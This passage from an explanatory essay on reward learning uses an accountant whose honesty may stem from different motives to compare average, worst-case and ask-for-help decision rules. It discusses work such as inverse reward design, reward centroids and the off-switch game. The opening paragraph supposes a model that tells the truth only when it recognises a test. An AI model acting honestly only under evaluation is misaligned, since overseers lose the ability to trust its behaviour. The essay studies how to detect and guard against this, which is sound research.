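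Evidence from inside the model therefore needs to be tested on the same changed cases as its behaviour. One would look for a pattern of internal activity that is present when the figure is true and the readers dislike it, and absent when the figure is false and they are pleased. Suppressing the pattern would be a stronger test than finding it. If the model then stops telling the truth in both tests and ordinary use, the pattern plays some part in its truthfulness. If its behaviour changes only in tests, the pattern may have more to do with recognising tests.

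## Making decisions while several reasons remain possible

An employer is considering the accountant for a post where nobody could discover a lie. Suppose a true report is worth 1 to him and a false one −3. He can have her supervised for 0.4 per report, which restores the observed case, with its audience and its fine. If she tells the truth with probability q when unsupervised, each unsupervised report is worth q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3 on average.

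The table uses the rates worked out earlier for lies that nobody can discover.

| Candidate | Truth without supervision | Value without supervision | Value with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honesty | 95% | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| B, reputation | 27% | −1.92 | 0.41 |
| C, punishment | 27% | −1.92 | 0.41 |
| D, mixture | 73% | −0.08 | 0.41 |
| Average | 56% | −0.78 | 0.41 |

If the four reasons are equally likely, the employer should pay for supervision. He would do better without it only if her reason is honesty.

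### How much evidence would change his mind

Supervised reports can't help him decide, because all four candidate reasons predict the same results. Learning that she has told the truth when a lie could not have been discovered could help. Unsupervised work becomes the better choice on average once he expects her to tell the truth more than about 85% of the time.

| Truthful results | Probability of honesty | Probability of B or C | Expected rate of truth | Value without supervision |
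|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 56% | −0.78 |
| 1 | 43% | 24% | 71% | −0.14 |
| 2 | 57% | 9% | 82% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 67% | 3% | 87% | 0.46 |

He therefore needs three truthful results before he would stop supervising her. The first tells him a good deal about her, but he would supervise her whether she told the truth or lied in that test, so a single such test is useful to him only if more can follow. If one result is a lie, he needs eight truthful ones instead of three.

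His starting opinion matters too, though less than when he had only the ordinary record. The trusting observer from earlier, who gave honesty 70%, needs one truthful result, while the cynic, who gave fear of punishment 70%, needs four.

Knowing her reason for certain would be worth only 0.1 per report on average, because there is a 25% chance that she is honest, and he saves 0.4 per report if she is. If he tests her by leaving a real report unsupervised, the first test makes him 1.19 worse off on average than supervising that report would. Even if that test revealed her reason completely, he would need about twelve more reports to make up the loss.

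### Averaging over the reasons

So far the employer has followed an average rule. Let L(k, x) be the loss from option x if candidate k is true, meaning how much worse x does than the best option under k. The rule is to choose the x that minimises

Σ P(k) · L(k, x)

where the sum runs over the candidates and P(k) is the probability of each. If the probabilities are right, no other rule does better over many such decisions. But when the record can't separate the candidates, P(k) is only the starting opinion. The rule also accepts some risk of a bad outcome. After three truthful results the employer stops supervising her, although there is still a 33% chance that this is a mistake.

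The employer must also average the four predictions, not the weights behind them. After two truthful results, the predictions average to an 82% chance of telling the truth when a lie is undiscoverable, which is below the 85% he needs to stop supervising. If he averaged the weights on honesty first, he would get 2.96. Someone with that weight would tell the truth 88% of the time, so he would wrongly stop supervising. The two methods differ because the logistic curve flattens out. A very honest accountant can't tell the truth more than 100% of the time, so her extra honesty doesn't make up for the lies of the others.

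The shortcut does work for a machine that acts on the person's reward instead of predicting her choices. Lazzati and Metelli use it in their reward centroid method of September 2025, where the *centroid* is the average of the reward functions that fit the behaviour. The value of a policy is a sum of rewards, so its average value over many reward functions equals its value under the average reward function. A machine can therefore minimise its average loss by planning with the centroid alone.

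The result depends on which rewards go into the average. Researchers most often treat every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior is biased, because it can make some policies more probable than others before anyone has observed anything. For example, suppose telling the truth leads to a choice of two later jobs and lying leads to only one. If we draw every reward at random from this range and ignore discounting, telling the truth is the better choice 62% of the time, because the better of two random jobs tends to have a higher reward than a single random job.

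It is debatable whether this is a fault, since having more options later is an advantage. But Lazzati and Metelli want a method for people with no prior knowledge, and think such people should treat all the policies an expert might show as equally likely. They replace the limit on rewards with limits on V, the value of each situation, and on how far each action falls short of the best. This removes the bias in the environment where the expert acted, though not necessarily in a new one. The new prior also depends on the original environment's dynamics, which would be strange if it were a belief about what the expert wants, but they defend it as a mathematical tool.

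With this prior, the centroid is log π(a | s). As we saw earlier, every reward that fits under the noisy choice model has the form log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. V is as likely to be positive as negative, so the terms containing V average to zero. For the accountant, the centroid assigns telling the truth a reward of log 0.953, or −0.05, and lying a reward of log 0.047, or −3.05.

The estimated reward assigns all of the difference between truth and lying to the act itself, as if the expert were Anna, who values telling the truth, rather than Beth, who values the trust that follows. If the fine is abolished and the machine treats its situation as unchanged, it will keep telling the truth. If it treats the situation as new, the estimated reward there is the same for truth and lying. In simulations on a 10 by 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction of every movement, and the method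 mostly repeated the expert's actions in the places she had visited. An expert trying to reach a destination would have changed direction. They acknowledge that earlier work had found errors with this kind of reward in new environments. The method is also limited to problems small enough to list every situation in a table.

Repeating her actions may be a sensible default for a machine that knows nothing else. But it gives the employer no evidence that she is honest, because the method would produce the same reward if she were afraid of the fine.

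### Guarding against the worst

If the employer would rather avoid a disaster than do well on average, he can choose the option whose worst result is best. The worst result is −1.92 without supervision, while the result with supervision is 0.41 whatever the reason, so he supervises. He still does so after three truthful results, because reputation remains a possible reason, though an unlikely one (1.5%).

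*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of caution to rewards that people write themselves. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. There is no lava where she tests the robot, so she doesn't think to penalise it. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through lava.

Their robot treats the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she was likely to write a given reward if following it would produce good behaviour, by her true standards, in the place where she tested it. Lava could have had any value there without changing the robot's behaviour, so the robot learns nothing about whether Alice minds lava. It then draws a sample of reward functions that could be the true one and looks for the route

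argmax over routes ξ of min over sampled weights w of w · φ(ξ)

where φ(ξ) counts the features met along the route. In simulated maps that were 5% lava, this robot entered the lava less often than a literal one. It also did so when Alice had no lava feature at all and the robot saw only 50 raw measurements of the ground. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, much as a false report might stop leading to a fine. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

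Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the worst case depends on what counts as zero. Suppose the employer measures every result relative to the unsupervised post, so that post is worth 0 under every candidate. Supervision is then worth −0.4 if she is honest and 2.33 if she cares about her reputation. Its worst result is now below 0, so under the same rule he should not supervise. His payoffs are in money, which has a natural zero, but an inferred reward has none, since adding a constant to it changes no choices. The researchers tried several reference points, and the average features from training worked best, probably because their test maps resembled the training maps.

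Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, solve this problem by applying the worst-case rule to losses. They choose the x that minimises

max L(k, x)

over all the candidates k that fit the evidence. For the employer, the largest loss is 2.33 without supervision and 0.4 with it. They call the smaller number the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the decision. Here it is the price of needlessly supervising an honest accountant. If he can't accept a possible loss of 0.4, he needs more evidence, because no choice between the two posts guarantees less.

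#### When caution goes too far

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if it had never seen either. The employer has a similar problem, since no number of truthful results completely excludes candidate B. He could ignore any candidate with a probability below 5%, but she would still have to tell the truth twelve times in a row before candidate D, the mixture, fell below that threshold and he stopped supervising her.

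When the possible rewards have no upper limit, the worst case is infinitely bad for every option. Someone has to set a limit, and it is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces.

There are also intermediate degrees of caution. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a formula that covers the whole range:

cautious value = −β log E[exp(−v/β)]

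Here v is an option's value under each candidate, E is the average over candidates, and a smaller β means more caution. The cautious value is close to the ordinary average when β is very large, and approaches the worst case as β approaches zero. After three truthful results, the unsupervised post has an average value of 0.46. Its cautious value is 0.44 when β is 10, still above the 0.41 for supervision, but only 0.19 when β is 1.

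Reversing both signs in the formula makes uncertain options look better than their average. Hahami and colleagues derive this optimistic version from a common Bayesian model of choice. They derive the cautious version by imagining an opponent who can make the reward worse but incurs a penalty for doing so. The employer therefore can't determine from his probabilities how cautious to be.

Developers of language models use such rules when several reward models disagree about a response. Hahami and colleagues cite evidence that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the average when there are few reward models or they make the same mistakes. They attribute this to discarding what the other models contribute. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a milder rule. The system generates several responses, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each one's estimated reward and returns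 the response with the highest result.

Some work that followed inverse reward design dropped its caution. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward for each training environment, then combines them into one probability distribution over possible true rewards. This should reduce the uncertainty, but the robot then plans with the average reward, and the paper acknowledges that this ignores any remaining uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps inverse reward design's assumption about how designers choose rewards, and assumes little about the true reward except that the robot can calculate approximate probabilities for it.

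### A different use of "minimax"

Choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest is often called a minimax rule. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for a way of estimating values from limited data. The method picks the values that keep the largest violation of a set of equations as small as possible, which doesn't protect against having the wrong reward.

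Fixing an anchor, a known average reward in each situation, settles the ambiguity about the reward. That reward must still be estimated from an expert's choices in one environment and used to plan in another. The obvious approach fits the reward first and then plans with it, so any error in the fitted reward carries over into the plan. The coupled approach solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels this error to a first approximation, but errors in estimating the dynamics remain.

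The researchers compared the two approaches on simulated patients with sepsis, with no treatment as the anchor. They had 2,500 records from the expert's environment and 25,000 from the new one. The coupled approach reduced the average squared error in the estimated value of situations from 83.4 to 6.7. But the treatment decisions hardly improved, with their shortfall from the best policy falling from 0.171 to 0.168.

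If the anchor relies on the assumption that every accountant is like Anna, as in the earlier example, better estimation doesn't make that assumption more likely to be true.

### Asking when the reasons disagree

A machine can also act when all the plausible candidates recommend the same thing and ask for help when they don't. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) turns this into a formula for a machine that imitates a person. The machine takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to that action, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks her for help.

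Suppose bookkeeping software imitates the accountant in this way. In the observed case, all four candidates assign a 95% probability to telling the truth and 5% to lying. These add up to 100%, so the software never asks. When a lie is undiscoverable, the lowest probability any candidate assigns is 27% for telling the truth and 5% for lying, so the software asks the remaining 68% of the time. This falls to 22% once evidence has ruled out B and C.

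Asking avoids both the gamble of the average rule and the permanent caution of the worst-case rule. It can also protect a machine from mistakes it couldn't undo. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a machine with two buttons, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low. The machine can't find out which is which by trying them, but someone who knows can tell it. They prove that by asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations, a machine can do nearly as well as the mentor in the long run, while the share of situations in which it asks falls towards zero.

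The average shortfall can shrink very slowly. In their guarantee, the total shortfall over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions along which situations differ. With the five features of the accountant's example, the power is 11/12, so halving the average shortfall takes about 4,000 times as many steps.

The guarantee also assumes that what the machine learns in one situation applies to similar ones. An office without a fine looks almost the same as an office with one, so software that judged similarity by how the ledger looks wouldn't ask. Its measure of similarity has to include the fine as a difference that might matter.

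Whom the software asks also matters. If it asks an accountant who only feared the fine, she will usually tell it to misreport once the fine is gone. It will have copied her correctly, but the firm wanted true figures. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) reaches a related conclusion about machines that let people overrule them. A machine has a reason to defer when it is unsure what the person wants and the person chooses well. That reason weakens as the person makes more mistakes. According to the paper, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone.

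The employer can't rely on what the accountant says about her motives, but he could ask a previous employer who has seen her work unsupervised. He could also pay for supervision only when the bonus is large or a lie would be hard to discover.

### When the record is enough

Some employers would object that a person's motive matters less than her record. They pay her for true reports, and she has produced them for years.

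Under the test Skalse and colleagues use, her record is sufficient whenever every reason that fits it leads to the same decision. The simplest case is a job that stays the same. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, in the original environment, the best policy under their centroid is also best under the expert's true reward, provided they have the right model of how the expert chooses.

Even in a new job, the employer doesn't always need to know her reason. If supervision were free, he would lose nothing by supervising her, whatever her reason. If it cost more than 2.73 per report, it wouldn't be worth the price under any of the four candidate reasons. He needs to know her reason only when the price is between 0 and 2.73, as it is here at 0.4.

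He can also do without a theory of her motives if her record includes enough cases where a lie would have gone undiscovered. Suppose he lists no reasons and starts by treating every rate of truth from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After she tells the truth in n such cases, the rate he should expect is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which first passes 85% when n is 5. Listing the four candidate reasons reduced the number of cases he needed from five to three, but it could have misled him if the list had been wrong.

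Those five results support only decisions about similar work. An accountant with candidate A's weights would very probably have told the truth in most or all of the five cases, when the bonus was worth 1 to her, but she would lie 73% of the time if the bonus were worth 5.
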